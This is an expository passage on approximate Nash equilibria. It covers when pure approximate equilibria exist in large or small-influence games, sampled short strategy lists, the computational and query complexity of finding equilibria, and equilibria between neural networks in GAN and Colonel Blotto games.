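The theorem for random games still helps explain why some large games have no pure approximate equilibrium. Such games must have some feature that independent payoffs lack, such as opposed interests or small groups who affect only one another. Both features are common in real situations and can be described briefly. For example, a lights game with 1,000 players is specified by a list of which of its 250,000 lights start on.

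## What if there are few players and very many strategies?

A random game between two players with many strategies almost always has a pure ε-equilibrium, but not every such game has one. Suppose each player in matching pennies has a million coins and chooses both a coin and a side to show, with payoffs that depend only on the sides. Each player has two million strategies, yet in every pure profile the loser can raise her payoff from 0 to 1 by showing the other side. We can copy the rows and columns of the payoff table in this way to build arbitrarily large games with no pure ε-equilibrium.

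With few players, small influence helps very little. In a two-player game, a simple best-reply argument guarantees a pure 2δ-equilibrium for any number of strategies, and the theorem based on random draws gives a weaker guarantee. In matching pennies where the winner earns δ and the loser earns nothing, the influence bound is δ, and in every pure profile one player has a regret of δ. The 2δ guarantee is therefore within a factor of two of the best possible, but it is useful only when the opponent barely affects a player's payoff.

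### Games without even a mixed approximate equilibrium

Finite games always have mixed equilibria, but with infinitely many strategies even mixed approximate equilibria can fail to exist. Abraham Wald described an example in 1945. Two players each name a whole number, and the player with the larger number earns 1 while the other loses 1. Both earn 0 if they tie. Any mixture one player uses puts little probability on large enough numbers, so the other player can name a number that earns an average payoff as close to 1 as they like. Since the payoffs sum to zero, at least one player earns 0 or less on average and could earn almost 1 by switching. The game therefore has no mixed ε-equilibrium for any ε below 1.

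Even a game with bounded strategies can lack mixed equilibria with small regret. In 1957, Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe published a game in which two commanders each divide one unit of force between two battlefields. The second commander already has half a unit stationed at the second field. Whoever has more force at a field gains 1 there and the other loses 1, and the second commander pays the first an extra 1 as compensation. The first commander can guarantee herself an average of at most 1/3, but the second cannot hold her below 3/7. In any pair of mixtures, the two regrets add up to at least the difference between these numbers, 2/21, so one commander always has a regret of at least 1/21, or about 0.048. This happens because payoffs jump at ties, where a tiny change in force can turn a defeat into a victory.

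Jumps in payoffs are sometimes less harmful than this. In an example from *All Games Have Equilibria*, two shops choose places on a street that runs from 0 to 1. Customers are spread evenly along the street and go to the nearer shop. One shop must stay between 0 and 0.8 and the other between 0.8 and 1. If the first shop stands a small distance t below 0.8 and the second stands at 0.8, the first could gain at most t/2 by moving and the second could gain nothing. Since t can be as small as we like, there is a pure approximate equilibrium for every positive tolerance. But there is no exact equilibrium, even in ordinary mixed strategies, because the first shop always gains by moving closer to 0.8 but loses customers if it gets there.

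The paper restores the existence of equilibria in all these games by allowing mixtures whose probabilities need to add up only over finite lists of outcomes, not over infinite lists as ordinary probabilities do. Such a mixture can give each whole number probability zero and still make the number drawn certain to exceed any given limit. If both players in Wald's game use mixtures like this, any particular number either might name instead is sure to lose, so neither wants to deviate.

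The two mixtures do not determine who wins, because any average payoff from −1 to 1 is consistent with them. The paper also considers limits of finite versions of the game, in which either one player always wins or they always tie, depending on whose list of available numbers goes further. In the game of Sion and Wolfe, the first commander earns 0.4 if both can place forces equally close to an even split, but only 1/3 if the second commander can get closer. The paper concludes that an infinite game is not fully specified until we say which large finite games it stands for. It is hard to see how anyone could carry out the two mixtures, since no procedure that ends with a particular number can give every number probability zero.

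### A short list of strategies

Every finite game has an exact mixed equilibrium, but if each player has a million strategies, that equilibrium may spread probability over all of them. Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta proved in *Playing Large Games Using Simple Strategies* (2003) that two players can do nearly as well with much simpler mixtures. They used k-uniform strategies, which are mixed strategies whose probabilities are all multiples of 1/k. A player can play one by listing k strategies, with repeats allowed, and picking an entry at random, so a 1-uniform strategy is a pure strategy. They showed that when two players have m strategies each, a k-uniform ε-equilibrium exists once k is at least 12 ln m/ε².

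The proof takes a mixed equilibrium and draws k strategies at random from each player's mixture. Suppose Ann and Ben each play a random entry from the list drawn for them. The payoff of any one of Ann's strategies against Ben's list is the average of k independent draws, each between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that this average is more than ε/2 from its expected value is at most

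2 · exp(−kε²/2).

Ann and Ben have 2m strategies between them, so the chance that any of their payoffs is that far off is at most 4m · exp(−kε²/2). This is less than 1 when

k > 2 ln(4m)/ε²,

so some pair of lists keeps all 2m payoffs within ε/2 of their expected values.

By the same argument as for small-influence games, Ann and Ben then each have a regret of at most ε. Each also earns within ε/2 of what they earned in the original equilibrium.

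When each player has a million strategies and ε = 0.1, the 2003 formula gives lists of 16,579 entries, but by the calculation above 3,041 are enough. With lists of that length, Ann uses at most about 0.3% of her strategies. Raising the number of strategies from a million to a trillion lengthens the lists only to 5,804 entries.

Ingo Althöfer had proved a similar result for zero-sum games in 1994, and he also showed that the logarithm is necessary. A hiding game shows why. Ann hides in one of 22 boxes and Ben opens 11 of them, which he can do in 705,432 ways. The winner earns 1 and the loser 0. Suppose Ann's mixture uses 11 boxes or fewer. Ben can open all of them and always win, so in an ε-equilibrium he must win with probability at least 1 − ε, which leaves Ann at most ε. But Ben always leaves half of the 22 boxes shut, so some box stays shut at least half of the time, and Ann would earn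 at least 1/2 by hiding there. Her regret is therefore at least 1/2 − ε, which is more than ε when ε is below 1/4, so for such ε she must use at least 12 boxes. In general, with N boxes, Ben has fewer than 2ᴺ strategies and Ann must use more than N/2 boxes, so the number of boxes she uses has to grow with the logarithm of the number of Ben's strategies.

### Searching through the lists

Since an equilibrium exists among the short lists, we can find one by trying them all. There are at most mᵏ lists for each player, and checking a pair only requires comparing payoffs. With k proportional to (log m)/ε², the search takes time

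m^O(log m/ε²).

For a fixed ε this is quasi-polynomial, which means it grows faster than any fixed power of m but far more slowly than an exponential such as 2ᵐ. Because the sampled lists also nearly preserve the players' payoffs, the same search can look for an approximate equilibrium with nearly the highest total payoff. The method is impractical, because with a million strategies and ε = 0.1 there are about 10^17,950 pairs of lists of 3,041 entries.

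Much faster methods exist when the tolerance is large. In one, Ann picks any strategy, Ben finds a best reply to it, and Ann finds a best reply to his. She then plays each of her two strategies with probability 1/2, while he plays his reply. Half the time Ann plays a best reply, and half the time Ben does, so neither has an average regret above 1/2. In matching pennies, Ann ends up tossing a fair coin while Ben always shows the same side, and her regret is exactly 1/2.

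Polynomial-time algorithms, whose running time is at most a fixed power of the size of the game, have slowly improved on this. Successive papers lowered the tolerance for two players to 0.382, 0.364, 0.339 and 1/3, and *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) reached about 0.3095. The guarantees get worse with more players. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives 1/2 as the best tolerance for three players, along with a general method that turns a tolerance of α for any number of players into 1/(2 − α) with one more player. The method gives 2/3 for four players and 3/4 for five, and the tolerance approaches 1 as the number of players grows.

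For small ε, there is probably no polynomial algorithm, although most computer scientists who meet a quasi-polynomial algorithm suspect that a polynomial one exists, as Tim Roughgarden remarks in *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018). *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?* (Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein, 2015) shows that for some constant ε the exponent of m in the running time must grow almost as fast as log m, assuming a conjecture about games on networks. In these games, each of n players on one side of a network has two strategies and interacts with three of the n players on the other side. The conjecture states that finding a mixed approximate equilibrium takes about 2ⁿ time, even if a small fraction of the players may have large regrets.

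The proof replaces the network with two players, each in charge of one side. Each new player picks a block of √n old players and chooses a strategy for every one of them, so she has about m = 2^√n strategies. Two such blocks have three connections between them on average, which is enough for the new players' payoffs to reflect the original game. Additional games make the new players spread their choices evenly over the blocks. Since 2ⁿ = (2^√n)^√n, a problem that takes time 2ⁿ becomes a two-player game that takes time about m^(log₂ m).

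In *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (2016), the computer scientist Aviad Rubinstein reached the same conclusion from a simpler assumption, the exponential time hypothesis for PPAD. PPAD is the class of search problems that always have a solution and are no harder than finding another end of a line in a huge, implicitly described graph, given one end. The hypothesis is that finding the other end takes time nearly exponential in the length of the graph's description. Rubinstein's theorem holds for some small constant ε, so it leaves open whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for tolerances between that constant and 0.3095.

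Three papers from 2026 strengthen the case that the search is close to optimal. OpenAI reported a proof of the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, which says that allowing a small fraction of failures does not make such problems easier. Together with the hypothesis for PPAD, it implies the 2015 conjecture about games on networks. Golowich (2026), in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, used GPT-5.6 to show that the search's dependence on ε is also essentially optimal. Under the same two conjectures, if ε shrinks as the game grows, but more slowly than 1/√m, no algorithm can replace the exponent (log m)/ε² with a smaller power of itself. Deng and colleagues showed that, if the hypothesis for PPAD holds, then for any ε below 1 some fixed number of players makes polynomial time impossible. The ε that polynomial-time algorithms can guarantee must therefore approach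 1 as the number of players grows.

The hypothesis for PPAD looks less secure than it did. It was modeled on the ordinary exponential time hypothesis, which states that deciding whether a logical formula can be satisfied takes exponential time when every clause contains three terms. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes that hypothesis with a computer-checked proof. Deng and colleagues point out that the new algorithm lowers the exponent only by a polylogarithmic factor, meaning a power of a logarithm, and that the hypothesis for PPAD already allows for savings of that size. The hypothesis for PPAD therefore survives, though a similarly surprising algorithm for PPAD no longer seems far-fetched. Roughgarden already thought in 2018 that it was far from clear whether the hypothesis was true. Part of the evidence for it is that algorithms that explore the graph one question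 at a time need exponentially many questions, but an algorithm that reads the graph's description could be faster.

### Copies of the players

Sampling lists is closely related to self-purification. Babichenko (2018), in *Small Support Approximate Equilibria in Large Games*, connected the two through the population game, the game of copies from which Azrieli and Shmaya derived Nash's theorem.

If the population game has k copies of each player and payoffs between 0 and 1, the influence bound is at most 1/k, however much the original players affected one another. In a pure profile, the fractions of a player's copies that choose each strategy form a k-uniform strategy for that player in the original game, and her regret is the average of her copies' regrets. Each pure ε-equilibrium of the population game therefore gives a k-uniform ε-equilibrium of the original game.

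In matching pennies, two copies of each player are enough for an exact equilibrium, with one copy showing heads and the other tails. Three copies cannot split evenly. If both groups split two to one, the largest regret is 1/3, the lowest possible for a pure profile.

Babichenko's further claim that every k-uniform ε-equilibrium of the original game gives a pure ε-equilibrium of the copies is true for ε = 0 but not in general, because the original player's regret is the average of her copies' regrets. If one of her 100 copies earns 0 when it could have earned 1, and the others play best replies, her regret is only 0.01 but that copy's regret is 1.

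Drawing k strategies from Ann's equilibrium mixture is the same as letting each of her k copies draw one. So the theorem of Lipton, Markakis and Mehta is self-purification applied to the population game. This also tells us what happens with more players. With n players, the payoff from a strategy depends on (n − 1)k draws, each of which can change it by at most 1/k. McDiarmid's inequality and a count over the nm combinations of player and strategy show that lists work whenever

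k > 2(n − 1) ln(2nm)/ε².

For two players this is the earlier formula. For ten players with a million strategies each and ε = 0.1, it gives 30,261 entries.

Babichenko's own constant is larger, but his bound also grows in proportion to n − 1, whereas the 2003 bound grew with n². If each player's payoff depends on only d others, d replaces n − 1, so in a sparse network the lists grow only with the logarithm of the number of players. He asked whether lists in general games must grow in proportion to the number of players. With Siddharth Barman and Ron Peretz, he showed that they need not, because a length polylogarithmic in n and m is enough.

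The derivation of Nash's theorem requires only enough copies. The population game has nk players, so the small-influence theorem applies to it as soon as

k ≥ 8n log(2mnk)/ε².

This holds for every large enough k, which gives the k-uniform ε-equilibria whose limit is an exact mixed equilibrium. Azrieli and Shmaya observe that the theorem used here involves no mixtures. By that theorem, if finitely many payoffs satisfy certain linear inequalities, then certain other inequalities hold at some pure profile. Nash's theorem, which is about mixtures, follows from facts of this kind by taking a limit.

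By the same reasoning, guessing works when the game has an equilibrium in which no strategy has a probability above c/m, for some constant c. With slightly longer lists, at least half of all draws from that equilibrium succeed. Any particular set of lists has a probability of at most (c/m)ⁿᵏ, so at least ½(m/c)ⁿᵏ different sets must succeed. Uniformly random lists therefore succeed with probability at least 1/(2cⁿᵏ). Since k grows with log m, the expected number of guesses is at most a fixed power of m when n, c and ε are fixed. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou proved this for two players, and Babichenko extended it to any number.

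If c = 1, the equilibrium is uniform over all strategies and at least half of the guesses work. For larger c, the bound on the number of guesses is a power of m that rises quickly with c. With two players, c = 2 and ε = 0.1, the bound grows roughly like m^277, which is technically polynomial but too large to be practical.

Theorists also use population games to transfer the difficulty of two-player games to games with many players and small influence.

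### When a strategy is a neural network

Some games that engineers care about have too many strategies to search one by one. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training changes to improve the network's results. In a generative adversarial network, one network turns random numbers into images, and another scores images by how real they look. Each is trained against the other. DeepMind used a related method to train agents for the video game StarCraft II. If we treat each setting of the weights as a strategy, a generative adversarial network is a two-player game with a continuum of strategies, and nothing so far suggests that it has a pure approximate equilibrium. Yet engineers usually train a single pair of networks, and the results are often good.

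*A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games* (Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2021) offers an explanation for zero-sum games, in which one player tries to raise a payoff and the other tries to lower it. The standard existence theorem, by Sion, requires that the average of two strategies also be a strategy, and that averaging one's own strategies never hurt. Weights fail the second condition, since averaging the weights of two good networks may produce a useless one. But in many of these games the payoff is linear in what the networks do. In one common version of the image game, the payoff is the average score of real images minus the average score of generated ones. If we average two scoring functions, or mix two sources of images equally, the payoff is the average of the original two payoffs.

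So the proof averages what the networks do. The average behaviour of two small networks may be impossible for any network of the same size to reproduce, and the proof deals with this in three steps.

The argument first lets each player choose any average of networks of a given size. Since all averages are available and the payoff is linear, Sion's theorem gives an equilibrium, but it may use infinitely many networks.

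The next step samples from that equilibrium, as Lipton, Markakis and Mehta did. There are infinitely many alternative strategies, so log m is no longer finite. But the payoff changes only gradually with the weights, so a finite grid of weight settings can stand in for all of them. The logarithm of the number of grid points takes the place of log m, and it is roughly proportional to the number of weights, d. If the payoff has a range of 1, the weights have a total length of at most 1, and moving the weights by a distance t changes the payoff by at most t, the number of networks needed is at most

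(4d/ε²) · ln(4√d/ε).

For d = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, this is about 2.9 million.

The last step combines all these networks into one. To average scoring functions, we can place the small networks side by side and average their outputs. This is exact, and it needs only as many weights as the small networks have in total. Mixing sources of images is harder. Each small network turns a random number between 0 and 1 into an image. The large network can cut that interval into equal pieces, one for each small network, and stretch each piece back to full length before applying the small network to it, so that the random number both selects a network and provides its input. The result is slightly wrong near the cuts, because the large network's output has to change continuously from one small network's output to the next, but larger weights make these transitions steeper and the error smaller.

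Together, these steps show that there is a single pair of large networks from which neither player could gain more than about ε by switching to any network of a certain smaller size. In the example with 1,000 weights, the large networks would need up to 2.9 billion weights each. Gidel and colleagues expect far fewer to be enough in practice. For instance, a scoring network that gives every image the same score holds the payoff at 0 whatever the other player does, so if the value of the game is 0, one small network is enough for that player.

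This is weaker than a pure ε-equilibrium, which would protect each player against every strategy the other could use, including networks as large as her own. Gidel and colleagues defend the restriction by arguing that real players have limits too. The best way to play StarCraft II, for example, depends on whether a player can perform 10 actions a second or 100. This defence is reasonable when the actual opponents have the assumed limit, but two companies that train networks of equal size get no protection from each other. The theorem also does not show that training finds the pair. Some restriction on the games is unavoidable, since Jin and colleagues had constructed a game that has no pure equilibrium and whose payoff is irregular in both players' strategies.

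### Soldiers on three battlefields

Gidel and colleagues tested the idea on the Colonel Blotto game, in which two commanders divide equal armies among several battlefields. With three fields, an opponent who knows how a commander has divided her army can always win by abandoning the field where she is strongest and taking the other two. For example, if she splits her army evenly, he can win two fields by sending half of his army to each.

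They trained one pair of small networks, each with four hidden layers of 16 units. Each network took 16 random numbers and returned a division of the army among three fields. They replaced the number of fields won with a smooth approximation so that they could train the networks using gradients. To test a trained network, they drew 5,000 divisions from it and searched for the division that did best against them.

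The gain from this best reply, averaged over 40 runs, fell during training. The networks learned to avoid even splits and splits that put nearly everything on one field, since both are easy to beat.

The experiment goes beyond the theorem, which covers only networks with one random input. It is still a mild test. The search for a best reply used gradient ascent, which could have missed a better one, so the measured gain is a lower bound on what the best reply would gain against the network. The game is also small compared with StarCraft II, with only three battlefields.

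### One network or many

In 2017, Arora and colleagues had instead proposed training mixtures of networks. They showed that a mixture of finitely many image generators and scoring networks could approximate an equilibrium. Other researchers went further and looked for equilibria among probability distributions over the networks' weights. Gidel and colleagues object that this is impractical for large networks and does not explain why a single pair of networks does so well. Arora and colleagues also had a result for single networks, but it needed a specially designed architecture and applied only to generative adversarial networks. The 2021 theorem uses standard fully connected networks and also covers other games.

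The two approaches are closer than they look, because a mixture of small networks behaves almost the same way as a large network that contains them. In the Blotto game, the single network has fixed weights but divides the army differently for each new set of random inputs, so it does not play a pure strategy in the ordinary sense. An opponent who learned the inputs could win two of the three fields. The StarCraft II agent also received a random input, a plan for the opening of the game that DeepMind drew from records of expert human players. In a pure ε-equilibrium, players could learn one another's choices and still gain at most ε. Here that holds only if they learn the weights but not the random input, and only for small enough networks. The apparent pure equilibrium between networks is therefore a mixed one in the game they are playing.

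By contrast, the scoring network in the image game needs no random input. The average of several scoring functions is another scoring function, and a player who uses it earns exactly what she would earn on average by choosing one of them at random. Averaging can replace chance in this way whenever a player's payoff is linear in something she is free to average. It can't when a player allocates soldiers, because sending the whole army to the first field half of the time and to the second the other half is not the same as sending half of the army to each.

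A network can also take a player's label as its input instead of a random number. *Solving Infinite-Player Games with Player-to-Strategy Networks* (2025) uses a single network of this kind for a whole population. The network returns a strategy for the player with that label, so one set of weights describes the strategies of a continuum of players.

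## What does a search gain by looking for a pure profile?

Every pure ε-equilibrium is also a mixed ε-equilibrium, so a method that finds a pure one has solved the mixed problem too. Restricting the search to pure profiles can only reduce the number of acceptable answers, so any gain has to come from fewer candidates, faster checks or a more useful answer. The restriction seems natural when a theorem guarantees a pure ε-equilibrium, because the search is sure to have a solution, and that solution is a short list of definite choices that anyone can check and people can follow without randomizing.

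### Searching without a guarantee

Without a guarantee that a pure equilibrium exists, a search may find nothing, and determining whether one exists can be very hard. Gottlob, Greco and Scarcello (2011) proved in *Pure Nash Equilibria* that deciding whether a compactly described game has a pure Nash equilibrium is NP-complete. A proposed equilibrium is quick to check, but a fast method for deciding whether one exists would also solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast method. The result holds even if each player has three strategies and at most three other players affect her payoff.

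The proof turns a logical formula into a game. The formula is a list of clauses, each of which holds if at least one of its terms is true, and the question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. The game has one player for each variable and one for each clause, and each player chooses "true", "false" or "pass". If the variable players choose a satisfying assignment and the clause players all choose "true", everyone earns the maximum payoff, so nobody can gain by switching.

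If a clause fails, its players' preferences cycle. The clause player prefers to pass, so her variable players prefer to pass too. She then prefers "false", so they prefer "true" or "false" again, and if the clause still fails, she prefers to pass again. The game therefore has a pure equilibrium exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula.

Tolerating small regrets does not help. All payoffs in this game are 1, 2 or 3, so anyone who can gain by switching can gain at least half the range. With payoffs rescaled to [0, 1], every pure ε-equilibrium with ε below ½ is therefore an exact equilibrium. The small-influence theorem does not apply, because one neighbour can move a player's payoff across the whole range.

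The problem is hard because the game's description is short. A computer can read through a table of every payoff, but for n players with two strategies each, that table has n · 2ⁿ entries (Schoenebeck and Vadhan, 2012, *The Computational Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Concisely Represented Games*).

### What the guarantee adds

When a pure approximate equilibrium is guaranteed to exist, the only task left is to find it. The guarantee also limits how hard that task can be. *PPAD-Complete Pure Approximate Nash Equilibria in Lipschitz Games* recalls that if a solution always exists and is easy to check, finding it cannot be NP-hard unless NP = co-NP. If it were NP-hard, we could turn any Boolean formula into games whose equilibria show whether some assignment satisfies it. If no assignment does, those equilibria would be a short proof that the formula is unsatisfiable, and most complexity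 theorists doubt that such short proofs always exist. The search can still be too hard for any fast algorithm, as the hardest problems in PPAD probably are.

We can rely on the guarantee only when we know that its condition holds. In a polymatrix game, where payoffs are sums of contributions from each opponent, we can compute the influence bound δ from the listed contributions. In a black-box game, a single unqueried profile could violate the bound. *PPAD-Complete Pure Approximate Nash Equilibria in Lipschitz Games* therefore accepts as an answer either a pure ε-equilibrium or two profiles whose payoffs violate the influence bound. One of these always exists.

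Every finite game has a mixed equilibrium, so guaranteeing that a pure ε-equilibrium exists only matches what is already known for mixed profiles. The guaranteed equilibrium may also give players low payoffs. Schoenebeck and Vadhan separately treat the problem of deciding whether a game has an equilibrium that gives each player at least a certain payoff. This problem is NP-complete even for two players and mixed strategies.

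### Checking a candidate

Suppose 100 players have two strategies each and we can learn payoffs only through payoff queries, each of which returns everyone's payoff at one pure profile. We can find every player's exact regret at a pure profile with 101 queries, one for the profile itself and one for each of the 100 profiles in which a single player has switched. With n players and m strategies each, this takes n(m − 1) + 1 queries, which *Lower Bounds for the Query Complexity of Equilibria in Lipschitz Games* rounds to mn.

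A mixed profile consists of n(m − 1) probabilities, here 100. They may be irrational, as in a three-player poker game from Nash's 1951 paper, so a computer may have to approximate them. The larger problem is computing a player's expected payoff from one strategy, which averages over up to 2⁹⁹ combinations of the other players' choices.

*The Query Complexity of Correlated Equilibria* (Hart and Nisan, 2013) illustrates this with the pairs who play matching pennies. The only equilibrium is for everyone to toss a fair coin, but confirming that it is exact takes essentially all 2¹⁰⁰ queries, because a player would no longer be indifferent if her payoff at a single profile were slightly higher.

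Estimating payoffs takes far fewer queries. If everyone tosses a fair coin, we can query random outcomes and average each player's payoffs from heads and from tails separately. *Bounds for the Query Complexity of Approximate Equilibria* (Goldberg and Roth, 2013) gives a formula for how many outcomes are enough. The table uses this formula for estimating every payoff to within 0.025 with 99% confidence.

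| What we check | Queries, 100 players | Queries, 1 million players |
|---|---|---|
| Pure profile, exactly | 101 | 1,000,001 |
| Fair coins for everyone, exactly | about 2¹⁰⁰ | about 2^1,000,000 |
| Fair coins for everyone, by sampling | 36,000 | 66,000 |

With more than about 56,000 players, checking the mixed profile by sampling takes fewer queries than checking the pure one exactly. Each random outcome tests all players at once, whereas the exact check changes one player's strategy at a time. But sampling has a 1% chance of a mistake, and it takes more queries when players use some strategies rarely.

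Pure profiles take few queries to check because they involve few outcomes. Hart and Nisan point out that checking any distribution over k pure profiles takes at most nmk queries. If only ten of the 100 players randomise, there are 1,024 possible outcomes, and an exact check takes at most about 200,000 queries.

In two other cases, a pure profile may not be much easier to check than a mixed one. In a polymatrix game whose contributions are known, expected payoffs are also sums, so a mixed profile can be checked with ordinary arithmetic. And if strategy sets are huge, even a pure profile can be hard to check. Suppose a player's strategy assigns true or false to each of 1,000 variables, and she earns 1 if the assignment satisfies a given formula and 0 otherwise. If her assignment fails, we can't tell whether she has any regret without knowing whether some other assignment satisfies the formula.

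### How much a finite list helps

The list of pure profiles is finite, but a game with 100 players and two strategies each has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 · 10³⁰. Checking them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

The length of the list is a poor guide to how hard the search is, though. Suppose each of the 100 players has one strategy that earns her far more than the other, whatever everyone else does. Then only one of the 2¹⁰⁰ profiles is a pure ε-equilibrium, so random guessing would almost certainly fail. But the 101 queries needed to check any one profile also show which strategy each player prefers, and those strategies together form the equilibrium.

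The search is easy in this game because of the structure of the payoffs. The existence theorem does not provide such structure, and its proof helps only someone who already has a mixed equilibrium.

### Using the answer

A pure solution is easy to put into practice. If an organiser assigns 100 volunteers to morning or evening shifts, she can publish the list, and each volunteer can check that the other shift would not suit him much better. If she publishes probabilities instead, the volunteers have to randomise as instructed, and nobody can tell from one day's attendance whether they did.

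Some of them may also regret the result, like the losers in matching pennies. In games with very small influence, self-purification makes this rare.

A pure solution helps most in games like the restaurant game, where a pure approximate equilibrium exists but coin tosses usually produce a bad turnout. An organiser can achieve that equilibrium by naming the diners.

### What pure profiles give up

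Mixed profiles can change gradually, and some methods depend on this. *Logarithmic Query Complexity for Approximate Nash Computation in Large Games* (Goldberg, Marmolejo-Cossío and Wu, 2018) studies games with two strategies per player and an influence bound of 1/n. If everyone plays each strategy with probability ½, nobody's regret exceeds ½, so finding a mixed ½-equilibrium requires no queries.

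In Goldberg and colleagues' next method, each player raises the probability of her better strategy to ¾, then goes back to ½ if everyone's changes have reversed her preference. Each opponent's probability changes by at most ¼, so no payoff changes by more than ¼, and the difference between a player's two payoffs changes by at most ½. So a player whose better strategy was ahead by more than ½ still prefers it. She plays the other one only a quarter of the time, so her regret is at most ¼. They show that the same limit holds for everyone else, and a more gradual version brings the regret close to ⅛.

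If players could only switch between pure strategies, a simultaneous move could change payoffs by up to 1, as when all the drivers switch to the same empty road. Moving one player at a time keeps the steps small, but the moves may then cycle. In matching pennies between 50 men and 50 women, the men gradually switch to the side most women show, the women gradually switch away from it, and the men follow.

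Drawing pure strategies from the result of the gradual method doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose again that each player has one strategy that is always better, this time by 1. If everyone plays it with probability ¾, each player's regret is ¼. But when 100 players each draw a strategy, about 25 of them draw the worse one and have a regret of 1. Self-purification needs a mixed equilibrium in which players almost never use strategies that are much worse than their best.

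Searching for a pure profile may also require a larger tolerance. With 100 players, two strategies and δ = 0.01, the small-influence theorem guarantees a pure approximate equilibrium with ε = 0.69, or about 0.35 with the sharper concentration inequality. The gradual method finds mixed profiles with less regret than that after a few rounds, and exact mixed equilibria exist. If the game is anonymous, the guarantee for pure profiles improves to 0.04. Individual games may have much better pure profiles than either theorem guarantees, but a search that stops at the guaranteed tolerance may stop before finding them.

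### A mediator instead

Someone who wants a definite recommendation for each player can also look for a correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. A mediator draws a pure profile from a publicly known distribution and privately tells each player her strategy. The distribution is an ε-correlated equilibrium if no player expects to gain more than ε by disobeying. When each player has two strategies, it is enough that no player would gain more than ε by always playing the same strategy. Every mixed ε-equilibrium is an ε-correlated equilibrium in which the mediator draws each player's strategy independently.

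Approximate correlated equilibria are easy to find in every game, whatever the players' influence. The players repeat the game, and each shifts probability towards strategies that would have earned more so far. The mediator then draws a round at random from the record of play. Hart and Nisan cite a bound showing that after 16 ln(2nm)/ε² rounds, the record is an ε-correlated equilibrium with probability at least ½. With 100 players, two strategies each and ε = 0.1, that is about 9,600 rounds. Each round takes 101 queries, so one attempt takes about a million.

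For games where each player has two strategies, Goldberg and Roth reduced the number of queries to order log n by sampling from all players' current probabilities and using the same samples for every player's payoffs. They also proved that no method can do better than order log n when ε is below ½. But their constants are large, so with 100 players and ε = 0.1 the formulas give about 650 million queries. Their method needs fewer queries than the simpler one only when there are tens of thousands of players.

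Goldberg and Roth also show that a solution consisting of a single profile can take more queries to find. In their example, players stand in a line. Each has one strategy with payoff 1 and one with payoff 0, and the choices of everyone ahead determine, in a random pattern, which is which. The game has exactly one pure equilibrium. A query reveals the right choice for fewer than two further players on average, so a search needs at least about n/2 queries. For large n this is far more than log n, although with the constants above the difference would appear only in populations of billions.

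The players have to trust the mediator to keep the recommendations private. In the 50 pairs, a player who learned her opponent's recommendation would know whether to disobey.

### Three meanings of "deterministic"

A solution, an algorithm and a method for extracting one solution from another can each be deterministic, and none of these implies the others. A pure profile is a deterministic solution even if a randomized algorithm found it. Trying all pairs of short strategy lists in a two-player game is a deterministic algorithm, but it produces a mixed solution.

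Restricting the search to deterministic algorithms can greatly increase the number of queries needed. Hart and Nisan proved that, for any tolerance below ½, a deterministic algorithm needs exponentially many queries to find an approximate correlated equilibrium. *Lower Bounds for the Query Complexity of Equilibria in Lipschitz Games* gives a simpler proof, again using pairs of players who play matching pennies. In any 0.1-correlated equilibrium of 50 pairs, no profile has probability above about one in 10 trillion. So if an algorithm finds such an equilibrium with a million queries, nearly all of the equilibrium's probability is on profiles the algorithm never queried.

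We can then change the payoffs at all the unseen profiles so that one player always earns 1 from whichever of heads and tails her recommendations favour less, and 0 from the other. A deterministic algorithm makes the same queries in the changed game, gets the same replies and returns the same answer, which is now badly wrong. This argument rules out any deterministic method with fewer than about 2 trillion queries, while the randomised method takes about a million per attempt. The argument doesn't apply to randomised algorithms because nobody can tell in advance which profiles they will query.

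*PPAD-Complete Pure Approximate Nash Equilibria in Lipschitz Games* gives a deterministic method for turning a mixed equilibrium of a polymatrix game into a pure one. When each player has two strategies, the method starts from a nearly exact mixed equilibrium and moves every player with a clear preference to her better strategy. It then goes through the remaining players, who are almost indifferent, one at a time. For each, it picks the strategy that keeps the sum of squared payoff differences, taken over all players who have been close to indifferent, from growing much. A small sum means that few players can have large regrets, and those few then switch.

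The resulting tolerance is δ · (70n²)^(1/3), which grows faster with n than the tolerance for random draws. With 10,000 players and δ = 1/n, it is 0.19 instead of 0.092. A standard technique should avoid most of this loss when payoffs are sums. The existence proof gives a bound below 1 on the chance that a random draw fails. We can fix the players' strategies one at a time, each time choosing one that does not raise the bound. One always exists because the current bound is an average over the player's options. Once every strategy is fixed, the profile either fails or it doesn't, so a bound below 1 means that it has not failed.

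Both methods need the expected payoffs of mixed profiles. In a black-box game, we can only estimate these by sampling, so extracting a pure profile has to use randomness. This does little harm, because we can check each pure profile we draw and draw again if it fails. Only the number of attempts is random. With 10,000 players, δ = 1/n and ε = 0.12, someone who has the mixed equilibrium would almost always succeed at the first attempt, and the check would take 10,001 queries.

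## How hard is it to find an equilibrium that is known to exist?

The existence proof for small-influence games also gives a procedure for finding a pure ε-equilibrium, which is to find a mixed equilibrium, draw one strategy for each player from it, and redraw until no player's regret is above ε. Checking each draw takes n(m − 1) + 1 payoff queries, and the draws almost always succeed, so the procedure is fast if the mixed equilibrium is easy to find. For some small-influence games, finding a mixed equilibrium is probably too hard for any fast algorithm.

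### Draw, check, repeat

At the largest δ that Azrieli and Shmaya's theorem allows, their argument shows only that a draw has some chance of success. Suppose that δ is half that size. The exponent in the concentration bound contains 1/δ², so it becomes four times as large. The chance that a given payoff strays more than ε/2 from its expected value is then at most 2/(2mn)⁴. There are mn payoffs, so a draw fails with probability at most

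mn · 2/(2mn)⁴ = 1/(2mn)³.

With a million players, two strategies and δ = 1/n, the theorem guarantees a pure ε-equilibrium for ε of about 0.011. If we accept 0.022, δ is half the largest value the theorem allows, and a draw fails less than once in 64 quintillion attempts. McDiarmid's inequality has an exponent four times as large, so it gives the same bound on the failure probability at 0.011.

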